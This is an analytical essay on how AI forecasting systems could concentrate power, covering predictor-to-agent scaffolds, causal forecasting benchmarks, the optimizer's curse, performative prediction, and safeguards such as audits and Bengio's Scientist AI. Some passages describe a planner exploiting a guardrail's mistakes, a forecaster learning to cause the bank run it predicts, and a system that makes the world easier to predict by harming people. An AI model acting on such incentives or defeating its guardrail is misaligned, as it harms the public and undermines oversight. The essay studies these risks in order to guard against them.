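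An opposition movement could use the same list to look for recruits. It would have to approach more than a hundred strangers to find each organiser, and any of them might report it to the police. It would also struggle to make such a list, even with an equally good forecasting system, because the state holds the phone records, camera footage and tax files.

Predictions about defection can also help the ruler's opponents. Suppose five generals will each abandon the ruler if they think he is more likely than not to fall. If only he sees a forecast that puts the chance at 60%, he can replace them or pay them more. If a newspaper publishes the same forecast, all five may leave, and the ruler falls partly because of the forecast. A challenger with no police or money can therefore gain from a public forecast, which gives rulers a strong reason to keep forecasts private by controlling who may use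 such systems and publish the answers.

### Acting before anyone can object

Political theorists have traditionally located power in winning open disputes, controlling which issues come up for decision, and shaping what people want. In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) add "pre-emptive power", which means anticipating what is likely to happen and changing the outcome in advance, as the ruler does with a secret forecast. They describe a pipeline in which an organisation predicts events, decides which ones matter, prepares responses and triggers them when certain conditions are met.

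Suppose a government's forecasting system gives an 80% chance of a dock strike in March. In February the government transfers the likely organiser to another port, announces a small pay rise and quietly hires replacement crews. The dockers never learn that the government expected a strike, so they have no decision to protest against or challenge in court.

One objection is that the government's power here comes from its authority over the port and its information about the dockers, and very little from its skill at forecasting. Tumin and Edelmann largely concede this. They write that pre-emptive power "does not reside in technology alone", and distinguish a forecast that only appears in a report from one that triggers an automatic response. The government could also have broken the strike without a forecast, by sending in the police.

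But breaking the strike that way would have been harder, and everyone would have seen it. Forecasting makes a government's existing authority easier to use and harder to notice. That makes those in charge harder to check, so power can become more concentrated. Tumin and Edelmann offer a framework, but they don't measure how large this effect is.

Pre-emption also makes it hard for the government to know how good its forecasts are. If it acts on every strike warning and no strikes follow, it can't tell whether the system was right or the dockers would have worked anyway. Officials will be tempted to count every quiet month as a success. The government could check by ignoring some warnings at random, but then it would have to let some strikes happen.

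## How a system that only predicts can be used to choose actions

The ministry wants its neighbour to sign a border treaty this year. It has four options, and for each one it asks its forecasting system how likely the neighbour is to sign by December if the ministry takes that option.

| Option | Chance of a treaty | Cost (millions) | Expected gain if the treaty is worth 1,000 million |
|---|---|---|---|
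| Do nothing | 20% | 0 | 200 |
| Threaten tariffs | 15% | 50 | 100 |
| Offer a loan | 35% | 100 | 250 |
| Pay for outside mediation | 45% | 300 | 150 |

If only the treaty matters, the ministry should pay for mediation. If it also cares about money, it should offer the loan. The system has returned nothing but four probabilities, and the ministry has supplied the goal, the options and the costs. In symbols, the procedure is

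$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(\text{goal}\mid do(a),\ \text{observations})$$

where *do(a)* means that the ministry deliberately takes action *a*.

If the ministry does this once, the system is an adviser. But the ministry can repeat the process. If it offers the loan and the neighbour's president rejects it on television, the ministry can add the rejection to the observations, draw up new options and ask again. A scaffold could do all of this automatically, collecting the news each morning, asking about each option and carrying out the one with the highest probability. The scaffold and the predictor together are then an agent whose goal is whatever the ministry typed in, even if the predictor has no goals of its own.

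An ordinary language model can suggest the options, and comparing them is cheap. At the $8 that Astral Codex Ten paid for one forecast, comparing a thousand options would cost $8,000. Comparing long plans costs more, since ten steps with four options each make more than a million possible plans. The ministry can save money by planning one step at a time, but each question must then specify what the ministry will do afterwards, because a loan might achieve little by itself and a lot if mediation follows. The ministry could ask for the chance of success if it takes this step now and chooses later steps the same way, though the system must then predict its own future advice.

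### From tool AI to Scientist AI

People have argued about this step since at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He criticised the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that such AI would be an agent. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could instead work like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. He called this "tool AI".

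Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that a route has only a few consequences a driver needs to know about. A plan from a far more capable system could have too many for anyone to check, so the software would have to judge which ones people care about. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen added an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A system that acts by itself doesn't have to wait for a person's approval and can learn from what it tries, so users have good reasons to turn tools into agents. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a pure forecaster doesn't work out the best action, but the ministry needed only a four-row table to do that.

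Bengio and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. It could happen by accident if an office began by consulting the forecasts and ended up approving whichever option ranked highest.

In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026, Bengio said he wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail on other companies' agents and then to build an agent from it, because the world is demanding agents. The agent would query the predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. When the interviewer pointed out that critics had once objected to how easily the predictor could become an agent, Bengio agreed that he would build the agent this way and said it could keep the predictor's safety guarantees.

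Those guarantees cover what the AI does of its own accord, but whoever controls it can drop the safety goal and ask only about the treaty.

Companies already sell the forecasting part of this procedure. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a function called "decision", which forecasts the outcome of each option a customer is considering, such as each possible supplier. Customers can call the company's forecasting tools from their own programs, so a few more lines of code could carry out the option with the best forecast.

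### Why a conditional forecast is not enough

A conditional forecast gives the chance of a crisis in a country that receives an emergency loan, while a causal forecast gives the chance of a crisis if the ministry decides to lend. Crises can be more common in countries that receive loans even when lending makes a crisis less likely, because lenders mostly make emergency loans to countries already in trouble. The table shows a hundred invented cases.

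| Condition beforehand | Received a loan | Received no loan |
|---|---|---|
| In serious trouble | 20 crises in 40 countries (50%) | 7 crises in 10 countries (70%) |
| Fairly sound | 1 crisis in 10 countries (10%) | 8 crises in 40 countries (20%) |
| All | 21 crises in 50 countries (42%) | 15 crises in 50 countries (30%) |

Countries with loans had more crises, so a ministry that looked only at the bottom row would refuse to lend. Yet within each group, countries with loans had fewer crises. To get the causal forecast, the ministry has to average over the countries' condition beforehand, *z*:

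$$P(\text{crisis}\mid do(\text{loan}))=\sum_z P(\text{crisis}\mid \text{loan}, z)\,P(z)$$

Half the countries were in trouble, so the chance of a crisis is 30% with a loan and 45% without one. This assumes that countries in the same group didn't differ in some other way that affected both whether they got a loan and whether they had a crisis.

In Alexander's political example, a bad economy in 2027 might be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, because a bad economy could help them win and then continue. One can't infer from this whether voting for them harms the economy. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that an AI could approach the causal answer by combining many conditional forecasts, one for each combination of background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for a machine. At least one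 company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method would fail if the list of facts left out an important cause. It would also fail if the list included a consequence of the action, such as the currency's recovery after the loan, because that would hide part of the loan's benefit.

The system can also misinterpret the operator's own decisions. Governments often mobilise because they have secret reports of an attack, so the system may treat "the ministry mobilises" as evidence that the enemy is coming, and conclude that mobilising makes war more likely. If the system has already read all the reports behind the decision, the decision adds no new evidence, and the forecast of war given that the ministry mobilises matches the forecast of war if the system's advice caused it to mobilise. An operator therefore gets better plans if it shares its secret reports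 with the system.

Readers could easily confuse the two. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading AI models put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.47%. The estimate was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI capabilities in March 2027 would reach each model's own 75th percentile (a level it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded). A regulator might infer that holding capabilities down would reduce the risk by a similar factor. But rapid progress could also be a sign that companies are racing and neglecting safety, and a cap on capabilities wouldn't necessarily change that.

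### How well AI answers these questions

When the institute first tested AI systems on conditional questions, in about late 2025, the systems did markedly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander gives no figures, but says the systems didn't seem to fully understand the questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected AI to improve gradually. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and wouldn't guess whether it beat an average smart person. They were working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

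Causal forecasts are harder to test, because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute's *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gets around this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers copied saved games, changed one thing, such as switching a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and let the game continue. All nine models they report on made somewhat better forecasts for the altered games when told about the change.

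Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without any change and 0.360 when told about the new republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. In a placebo condition with no real change, it scored 0.165, so the word "if" alone didn't confuse it. The altered games may have been harder to predict. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations.

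Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger Freeciv test with eleven models and eleven kinds of change, including to a civilization's money, cities and attitudes towards its neighbours. They compared the effect each model predicted with the difference between the altered and unaltered games:

$$\text{capture}=1-\frac{\sum|\text{predicted effect}-\text{actual effect}|}{\sum|\text{actual effect}|}$$

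A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b. Ten predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they badly misjudged the size. They changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which should have had little or no effect, as for real ones. Even when the direction was right, 17% to 35% of predictions, depending on the model, were more than twice the actual effect.

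Models that were good at ordinary forecasting weren't reliably good at predicting the effects of a change. Of the eleven models, GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities in the unaltered game but only eighth at predicting whether a change would raise or lower them.

Some of this weakness seems fixable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself and +0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. The game is partly random, so the score would have been only about +0.39 even with complete knowledge of the game's state. Nobody can write such a manual for diplomacy, but the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, were not in the test and may need less help.

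Forecasts of this quality can still improve decisions. Li and colleagues had four models advise an AI player. Choosing the best plan from the advisers' and the player's own raised the player's average score by 2.36 points. Kimi K3 was the best ordinary forecaster of the four, but the player did worse with Kimi K3's advice than when it reviewed its own plan, while advice from Opus 5 and Sol helped. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers could also try each plan in several trial games before choosing one, then measure the chosen plan in new games, whereas a ministry can't rehearse a treaty negotiation this way.

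### Choosing the option with the luckiest error

Without trial runs, the ministry has to rely on its forecasts. If it chooses the option with the highest forecast, that option will usually have ranked first partly because it is good and partly because the system overestimated it. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

Imagine that the ministry's options have real chances of success averaging 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The system's forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If both follow a bell curve, the average results are:

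| Options compared | Forecast for the chosen option | Its real chance | Real chance of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 32% | 35% |
| 20 | 51% | 34% | 39% |
| 100 | 58% | 36% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 37% | 46% |

Comparing more options improves the ministry's real chances, but it raises the ministry's expectations much faster. After a thousand comparisons, the ministry believes its chosen plan has a 66% chance of working, compared with 30% for an option chosen at random. The plan's real chance is 37%. If the treaty is worth 1,000 million, the ministry would be willing to pay 300 million for the improvement it expects. The real improvement of 7 points is worth only 70 million, so the ministry would have done better to choose an option at random.

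A well-calibrated system would avoid this loss by moving its estimates towards the average to allow for the size of its errors. It would give the winning plan about 37%, and the ministry would know not to pay 300 million. So the curse is a failure of calibration on the questions the ministry asks, and it can occur even if the system is well calibrated on elections and share prices. The ministry can't easily check calibration on its own questions, because it sees what happens only for the one plan it carries out.

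Rare mistakes are more dangerous than random noise. A system might forecast 999 plans correctly, none with more than a 50% chance of success, but give a 95% chance to one that will almost certainly fail. A search for the highest forecast would pick that plan every time, even though a test on randomly chosen plans would nearly always miss the error. In the interview, Bengio compared this to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a chatbot's safety rules. A clever planner trained separately from the guardrail could find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe.

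One of his remedies is to have the system estimate how reliable each answer is and reject the unreliable ones, although he says that his mathematical guarantees don't depend on this. A ministry could similarly prefer a plan with a 40% to 50% chance of success to one whose chance might be anything from 20% to 90%. He would also train the planner and the guardrail as one network, so that the planner doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He considers the problem hopeless if somebody else builds the planner to defeat the guardrail.

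If the system overestimates a plan's chance of success, an operator seeking power wastes money or loses a war, but if it underestimates the harm the plan would do, other people suffer, and the operator may not care.

Two findings suggest that current systems make the kind of errors that mislead planners. Andrews and Sarkar found that language models' probabilities became less consistent when the events had more logical connections, as alternative routes to the same goal usually do. Lee and colleagues report an analysis in which models forecast the level that civilizations' treasuries had a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, the treasuries fell below that level about half the time. A planner using those forecasts would take far too many risks with money.

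### Forecasts that change what they predict

Announcing a forecast is also an action, and it can change the outcome. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns in *From Prediction to Foresight* that forecasts could come true because they influenced decision-makers, markets or the public.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a formal treatment in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if using it changes the outcomes it is about. For a single probability *p*, let *f(p)* be the chance that the event happens once *p* is public. The forecast is stable if *p* = *f(p)*, meaning that it is correct for the world it helps to create. The optimal forecast is the one with the lowest expected error after counting its own influence. With the Brier score, that error is

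$$f(p)(1-p)^2+\big(1-f(p)\big)p^2$$

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if there is no run. Depositors ignore published forecasts below 20%, but a higher one makes them rush to withdraw their money, and the bank then fails 99% of the time. A forecaster would be perfectly calibrated if it always published 5% for such banks, or if it always published 99%. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475 for 5% and 0.0099 for 99%. A system trained to be accurate after publication would therefore learn to announce 99% and cause the run.

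Sometimes no correct forecast exists. If a government reinforces its border whenever the published chance of attack is at least 30%, and reinforcing it cuts the real chance from 60% to 10%, then any number the forecaster publishes will be wrong.

An operator who decides what to publish can take advantage of this. A ministry that has bet against the bank can announce a 99% chance of failure, collect its winnings and point out that the forecast was right. It can also mislead people with forecasts that don't affect the outcome. If the system gives calibrated odds for a hundred foreign banks and the ministry publishes only the ten most alarming, those ten will still fail about as often as predicted, so a check of the published record would find nothing wrong. But readers would get a much gloomier picture than the ministry has. The ministry could also use the planning procedure to choose its announcements,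 by asking how likely the neighbour's government is to fall after each one. All this depends on people believing the ministry, and a second trusted forecaster who said 5% might stop the run.

Bengio and colleagues propose having the system make predictions about an imagined world that it can't affect, so that it has no incentive of its own to steer events. In the bank example, it would then answer 5%, regardless of how depositors would react to reading the forecast.

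*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, 2017) describes a way to train for this. The trainers hide a random share of the answers, say one in a hundred, and score the system only on those. Nobody reads the hidden answers, so they can't start a bank run, and the system scores best by giving 5%. It can't predict which answers the trainers will hide, so it gives 5% every time. The method needs outcomes that arrive fairly soon and enough hidden cases to learn from, and both are easier to get for banks than for wars.

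The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would withhold harmful forecasts, but a refusal can itself reveal information. If the system normally answers questions about banks and refuses only when one is in danger, depositors will soon learn to withdraw their money when it refuses.

Having the system answer as if nobody will read the answer does little to stop the ministry from using it to plan. The ministry's question about the treaty already specifies the action, so the system can estimate what a loan would achieve without considering why the ministry chose it. The estimate may be somewhat too low, because the system assumes that the ministry will make its later decisions without the system's help. If the estimates for all four options are too low by about the same amount, the ministry will still choose the same one.

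## Whether one operator could keep the advantage to itself

A neighbouring government with an equally good system can do anything the ministry can do with its own. It too would see the currency crisis coming and know which election result to prepare for. The forecasts can concentrate power in the ministry only while it stays ahead. It could lose its lead if rivals build equally good systems, its actions reveal its forecasts, or the people it is forecasting change their behaviour.

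### How fast rivals catch up

No company had a clear lead in AI forecasting in 2026. By July, Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had reached about the level of superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that three entries from Torchcast, which combines its own models with commercial ones, led the early ranking on dataset questions. In November, Alexander named three more specialists: FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. That makes at least seven developers near the top, though no single test has compared them all.

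The rankings also change quickly. The Preseen bot that came third in the spring Metaculus Cup was 40th partway through the summer one. On the leaderboard that de Neufville published in August, the bot laertes was first, cassi was fourth and manticAI was fifth.

Ordinary commercial models are not far behind the best specialised forecasting systems. In July, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten put the gap at 9 to 12 months, and by November he thought it was about six. These are one well-informed writer's impressions, so the gap may not have narrowed. His best evidence in July was a Metaculus finding that a good scaffold improved forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. That finding was already about nine months old, and several people in the field told him the figure was too low. Still, on any of these estimates, a specialised system is at most about a year ahead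 of a model anyone can pay to use. Alexander thinks the startups' "moats are pretty small" and expects the big AI companies to copy them.

If the specialists keep improving, ordinary models could stay six months behind them for years. The value of that lead depends on how much AI forecasters improve in six months. In July, Alexander estimated that bots were gaining 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale, or about 5 points in six months. That was also roughly the gap he saw between the best AI systems and top professionals. A six-month lead will be worth more if progress accelerates, but it will become almost worthless if AI forecasting levels off near the human standard, even if the ordinary models never speed up.

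Public rankings can't rule out a secret system that is far better. An intelligence service that had one would have no reason to enter it in a tournament. But seven developers, several of them small companies, have reached similar results in public, so the basic methods can't be very hard to find. A secret system that was far ahead would probably need something these developers lack.

### Forecasts that leak and people who adapt

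The ministry also gives away information whenever it acts. In Kyle's model, a single round of trading puts half of the informed trader's private information into the price. Similarly, if the ministry suddenly invites an obscure opposition leader to dinner, other embassies will wonder what it expects to happen.

But leaks reveal only the forecasts the ministry acts on. A trading desk that makes ten bets a week reveals ten forecasts to its rivals, who still don't have its forecasts for the next week's questions. Leaks therefore limit how much the ministry can earn from each forecast, but they don't end its lead.

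Opponents who know about the system can do more to undermine its forecasts. They can randomise their moves or plant false evidence, as armies do in war. Protesters can organise at the last minute, and a central bank can vary the timing of its decisions. But to be unpredictable, they often have to give up the choice they would have preferred.

The ministry's edge should last longest on events and people that don't adapt to its forecasts. These include natural events, such as harvests and the spread of a virus, and people who don't know they are being forecast, such as borrowers who might default.

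### What could keep a lead exclusive

Private data are the hardest advantage to copy. Suppose Ben, the ministry's better loan forecaster, does better because he uses payment records that only the ministry holds. A rival could buy the same AI, but without the records it would be like his colleague Anna, who gives every borrower a 30% chance of default. Better models might infer some of what the records contain, but probably not all of it.

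More computing power allows longer analysis. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gives an idea of how much this can help. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses the same model, solved nine for $1,888. The organisers worry that the cost of computing could become a barrier to basic research.

Forecasters probably gain less from extra computing. Those ten problems all had solutions to find, but analysis in March can't reveal a decision that a president won't make until May. Extra computing does let an operator ask more questions. At $8 each, a thousand forecasts a day would cost about $2.9 million a year, which the ministry and most of its rivals could afford.

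An AI company could also use a new model for forecasting for months before selling it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that she expects significant gaps between AI developers and significant delays in deployment, even without a sudden jump in capability.

The gap between the leading models and those anyone can download gives a rough idea of how long such a lead might last. First Proof cites a May 2026 estimate that downloadable models were about four months behind on general benchmarks. But in its own mathematics test, the downloadable model Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. Downloadable models can therefore be much further behind on a particular task than on general benchmarks, and forecasting could be such a task.

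Speed matters mainly in trading, where six firms dominate the races to trade first in London. State secrecy can keep rivals from copying an operator's lead or adapting to it, but it also limits how freely the operator can use what it knows, as it did with Ultra, the Allied codebreaking intelligence of the Second World War.

Of these advantages, private data are the most closely related to forecasting, and they belong mostly to governments, banks and large technology companies that are already powerful. Computing power and unreleased models are advantages in AI generally. A company or state that led the world in both could use them to write software, design weapons and run agents as well as to predict elections. If it came to dominate its rivals, forecasting might be a small part of the reason, in which case a rule against forecasting would do little to limit its power.

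### What six months are worth

Suppose the ministry's trading desk is the only one that knows that certain contracts priced at 55 cents have a 60% chance of paying out. With the best stakes under Kelly's formula, its capital grows by about 0.0051 per bet in logarithms. If it makes ten independent bets a week for 26 weeks, typical growth is

$$\frac{W_{\text{end}}}{W_{\text{start}}}=e^{0.0051\times 260}\approx 3.8$$

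The next table compares this with two cases in which the price reacts. In one, other traders push the price to 57.5 cents from the start, which halves the edge. In the other, the price rises steadily from 55 to 60 cents over the period, so the edge is gone by the end.

| Length of lead | Bets | Price stays at 55 cents | Price at 57.5 cents throughout | Price rises steadily to 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
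| 6 months | 260 | 3.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 9 months | 390 | 7.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 520 | 14 times | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |

The difference between Alexander's estimates of six and twelve months matters much less if prices react than if they never do. Multiplying money by 1.6 in six months would still be a very good return for a trader.

The desk could also lose money through bad luck. It needs to win at least 150 of its 260 bets to make a profit and can expect to win 156, so it has about a one-in-five chance of a loss over the six months, even though its forecasts are perfect and nobody else has caught up. Because results can be poor even when the forecasts are good, the desk might give up on an excellent system, or a rival might be slow to notice that the ministry had one.

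For a rich operator, the size of the markets matters more than the length of the lead. A desk that starts with €10,000 never needs to stake much more than €4,000 if its capital grows as expected, but one that starts with €100 million should stake €11 million on its first bet. If each market can absorb only €50,000 at the original price, the larger desk will earn an average of about €1.2 million from 260 bets, a gain of 1.2% instead of the 280% it would expect without that limit.

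The formula doesn't apply to the ministry's other uses of its forecasts. A temporary lead can have lasting effects when the operator uses it to take something that rivals can't take back. For example, if only one government knows for six months that a neighbour's army is about to collapse, it could change a border for good, even if everyone has the same system by the end of the year.

### Forecasts on tap

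Some researchers think good AI forecasting could make power less concentrated. Hadshar wants public forecasting and fact-checking tools that help courts and civil society, and thinks legislators, judges and investigative journalists should have access to the best AI models. She is more confident in these general aims than in any particular measure. But she prioritizes tools that help people understand what is happening, because they would help against several routes to concentrated power.

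Suppose the government asks parliament for emergency powers because its secret system gives a 60% chance of riots. A parliament without a forecaster has to trust the government or guess. If parliament has its own system and that system gives 10%, it can ask what the government knows that it doesn't. If the difference comes from police reports, parliament also needs to see those reports, because equal access to AI gives little protection when the government controls the data.

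In one essay, Forethought imagines a future in which "superforecaster-level forecasting and scenario planning are available on tap", but says that access to the best AI and computing power will probably be unequal. It suggests that elites might keep good information for themselves while everyone else's view of the world stays distorted. It also argues that an early advantage could grow, because people who reason well are better at recognising and building tools that help them reason.

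Access to AI forecasters was already uneven in July. Astral Codex Ten knew of only one specialised forecaster that the public could use, FutureSearch's, while Preseen had a waiting list. Anyone could still ask ChatGPT or Claude a forecasting question.

Hendrycks and colleagues think forecasting systems from different organisations may independently reach similar answers, which would help people agree on the facts and trust the forecasts. They want developers to test the systems publicly across many subjects, and leaders at all levels to use them. If the systems converge, no operator will have much of an advantage from its model alone.

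There is a little evidence that different operators' systems converge on similar forecasts. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. They gave chances of 1% and 2.2%, respectively, that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Two questions are very little evidence, and systems that use the same commercial models and read the same news can make the same mistakes. Alexander, who supports the treaty, decided that such an unusual question was probably outside the two systems' competence.

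Forecasts that look similar can still leave room for profit. If the market price matched Preseen's 2.2% and the true chance were FutureSearch's 1%, a bettor who knew this would have a growth rate of about 0.0042 per bet, not far below the ministry desk's. The difference between the two forecasts would hardly matter to a reader deciding whether to campaign for the treaty.

Hadshar points out that a tool that helps people coordinate can also help them coordinate a coup. Plotters could likewise use a free forecaster to predict which generals are likely to join them. Wide access could make coups more or less likely, depending on whether the public and the courts used the forecaster as effectively as the plotters did.

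### Publishing forecasts and recording questions

The simplest remedy is to publish the forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, sets probabilities and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside forecasts from experts and Metaculus users. Readers can also see which questions changed after the forecasts were made, which makes it harder for anyone to change the standard by which the forecasts are judged.

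But publication helps the public only with the questions someone chose to publish. The comparison on that page used Metaculus forecasts from 11 August, while an operator could ask for new odds every morning. A law requiring immediate publication of every forecast would also remove much of a company's reason to build a better system, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Delaying publication by a month would protect that incentive, but most of the profit might be gone before the public saw the forecast.

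A law could instead require large operators to keep a tamper-proof record of every question and answer, and to let independent auditors inspect it. The auditors would then see if, for example, a ministry had asked about a hundred banks and published only the ten most alarming answers, or had asked which journalists were likely to investigate the president.

The ministry could avoid the audit by putting its sensitive questions to another system. An ordinary commercial model would do, though its accuracy would be a few months behind. Foreign spies would also want the audit record, since it would list everything the government was worried about. Somebody also has to control the auditors. Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs. Auditors would be a better check on the ministry if they reported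 to parliament instead of the minister.

### Equal access and competing forecasters

Sharing computing power could narrow the gap between strong and weak operators. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving every citizen a digital key to a share of their country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or rent out. They compare this to workers' ability to withhold their labour. But a rich operator could rent many of these shares, since many citizens might prefer the money to a forecasting tool.

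Alexander places more hope in markets where many AI forecasters bet against one another. He worries that a company might bias its system, that governments might force companies to do so, or that the training data might introduce bias. In a market, a biased system would lose money to better ones. Because AI makes research cheap, hundreds of systems could bet on questions that no human expert would spend time on, and the public could read the price without having to trust any one company.

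A market spreads power best if the forecasting systems trading in it are really different. Hundreds of bots built on three commercial models might share the same biases, and the market price would then reflect them. A market also pays its best forecaster, so an operator with a lasting lead would keep collecting money from other traders. Those profits would be the cost of getting its knowledge into a public price. They would be small if several systems were about equally good, and largest if one was far ahead, which is when the market would do least to spread power.

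### LawZero's board

LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, is trying to deal with the problem before it has a finished system. Goldman reports that its board, which includes Bengio and is chaired by Nike Foundation founder Maria Eitel, is meant to keep LawZero's work grounded in democratic values and human rights.

The board can control only LawZero's own decisions. If LawZero publishes its methods, a government can build its own version and ignore the board. If LawZero keeps them secret, it may itself become the operator with an exclusive lead.

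LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. State money makes the project less dependent on a few rich donors, but the board could find it harder to refuse if one of those governments wanted the system for its intelligence service.

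### A coalition of governments

Bengio would like several governments to share control of the most advanced AI. An early version of this idea was his "plan B" in case regulation failed. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* describes it as a response to misuse, concentrated power and threats to humanity's future. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a coalition that would develop safe AI under a treaty, with verification so that members wouldn't have to trust one another. It would begin with democracies and eventually include the whole world. He argued that ten governments working together could withstand one bad member, whereas a single government might be corrupted by the power AI gave it.

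Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments could form a coalition to oppress everyone else. He added that one of them might seize control of the coalition, or that their leaders might use the AI against their own citizens. He wasn't sure a coalition was better than leaving AI to a company, since companies don't yet have armies. Bengio replied that the treaty would have to set out the members' mission and commitments clearly. He compared the plan to the hopes behind the United Nations, conceded that those hopes may never have been fulfilled, and offered no guarantee that a coalition would work.

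*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes a similar proposal for "bridge powers" and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Both show that countries can build difficult things together, but they are weaker evidence that countries can stop each other from misusing what they build, since a member of CERN can't secretly use a particle accelerator to gain an advantage over its neighbours.

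Bengio's argument about bad members depends on who can use the system. Suppose each of ten governments has an independent 10% chance of having a leader who would abuse the system. If six governments have to approve each use, the chance that at least six have such leaders is about one in 7,000. If every government has its own copy, the chance that at least one abuses it is 65%. The real risks aren't independent, because the same crisis or temptation could affect several governments, but joint control would still be much safer than ten separate copies.

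Joint control of a forecasting system would mean keeping it in one place and sending every question through a shared office. Each member would have to let the others see its questions, including those about them.

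## Whether a narrow science and forecasting system is safer than a general agent

A board or a treaty may fail to restrain the ministry, so it matters which kind of system the ministry has. A forecaster could be safer than a general agent for some people and no safer for others. An agent that copies itself to a foreign server and resists shutdown endangers everyone, including the ministry. If the ministry uses a forecaster to predict which generals are about to desert, the danger is to those generals rather than to the ministry.

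### Three meanings of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in the subjects it covers, in what it puts out, or in what it may do.

| System | Subjects | Output | What it may do by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Weather | Forecasts | Nothing |
| Currency-trading program | Currencies | Orders | Trade |
| Scientist AI's predictor | Anything people have written about | Probabilities | Nothing |
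| General agent | Almost anything | Text, code and commands | Whatever its operator permits |

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues list several separate ways to make an AI less dangerous, including limiting its knowledge to one field and limiting its actions. Their own design limits the AI's actions but not its knowledge. LawZero wants to restrict the system's actions and keep it free of goals while making it as intelligent as possible, with an understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope".

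A political forecasting system could hardly work without broad knowledge. To estimate the risk of a border war, it may need information about harvests, tank maintenance and the president's health. If its developers removed all its information about viruses, it would be less useful to a terrorist but also worse at forecasting epidemics.

Even if the system gives out only probabilities, a patient user could extract a recipe without asking for one, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of a million options. The design also allows the system to show the reasoning behind a probability, such as the outline of a proof.

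### How Scientist AI would work

First, software labels almost every statement in the training text as a claim that somebody made, and records the source and date. From a flat-earth website, for example, the system learns that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. This is a true statement about what the society said. The software labels only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements as facts.

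To explain why someone made a claim, the system has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. For example, a finance minister might say the currency is safe because it is, or to prevent a panic. The user can then ask the system whether the currency is safe, rather than what a minister would say about it.

The developers train the predictor towards what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. This means starting with a probability for every possible explanation of the world, with simpler explanations getting higher ones, and then adjusting each by how well it accounts for the data:

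$$P(\text{explanation}\mid\text{data})\propto P(\text{data}\mid\text{explanation})\times P(\text{explanation})$$

For example, the system might start out 80% confident that the neighbour's central bank has ample reserves. It then learns that the bank has borrowed abroad at a very high interest rate, which would happen 10% of the time with ample reserves and 60% of the time without them. The system's confidence falls to 40%. If the chance of a currency crisis is 5% with ample reserves and 50% without, the system's forecast probability of a crisis is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%.

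Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every possible explanation, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. A second component, the "explainer", suggests intermediate statements worth considering, such as the one about reserves.

Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers also must not choose between two versions by checking which forecast better after release. The reason, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, is that a system rewarded for its future accuracy could benefit from making the world easier to predict, for instance by getting people to kill each other. Events after release can enter a later version's training data, but only as ordinary records.

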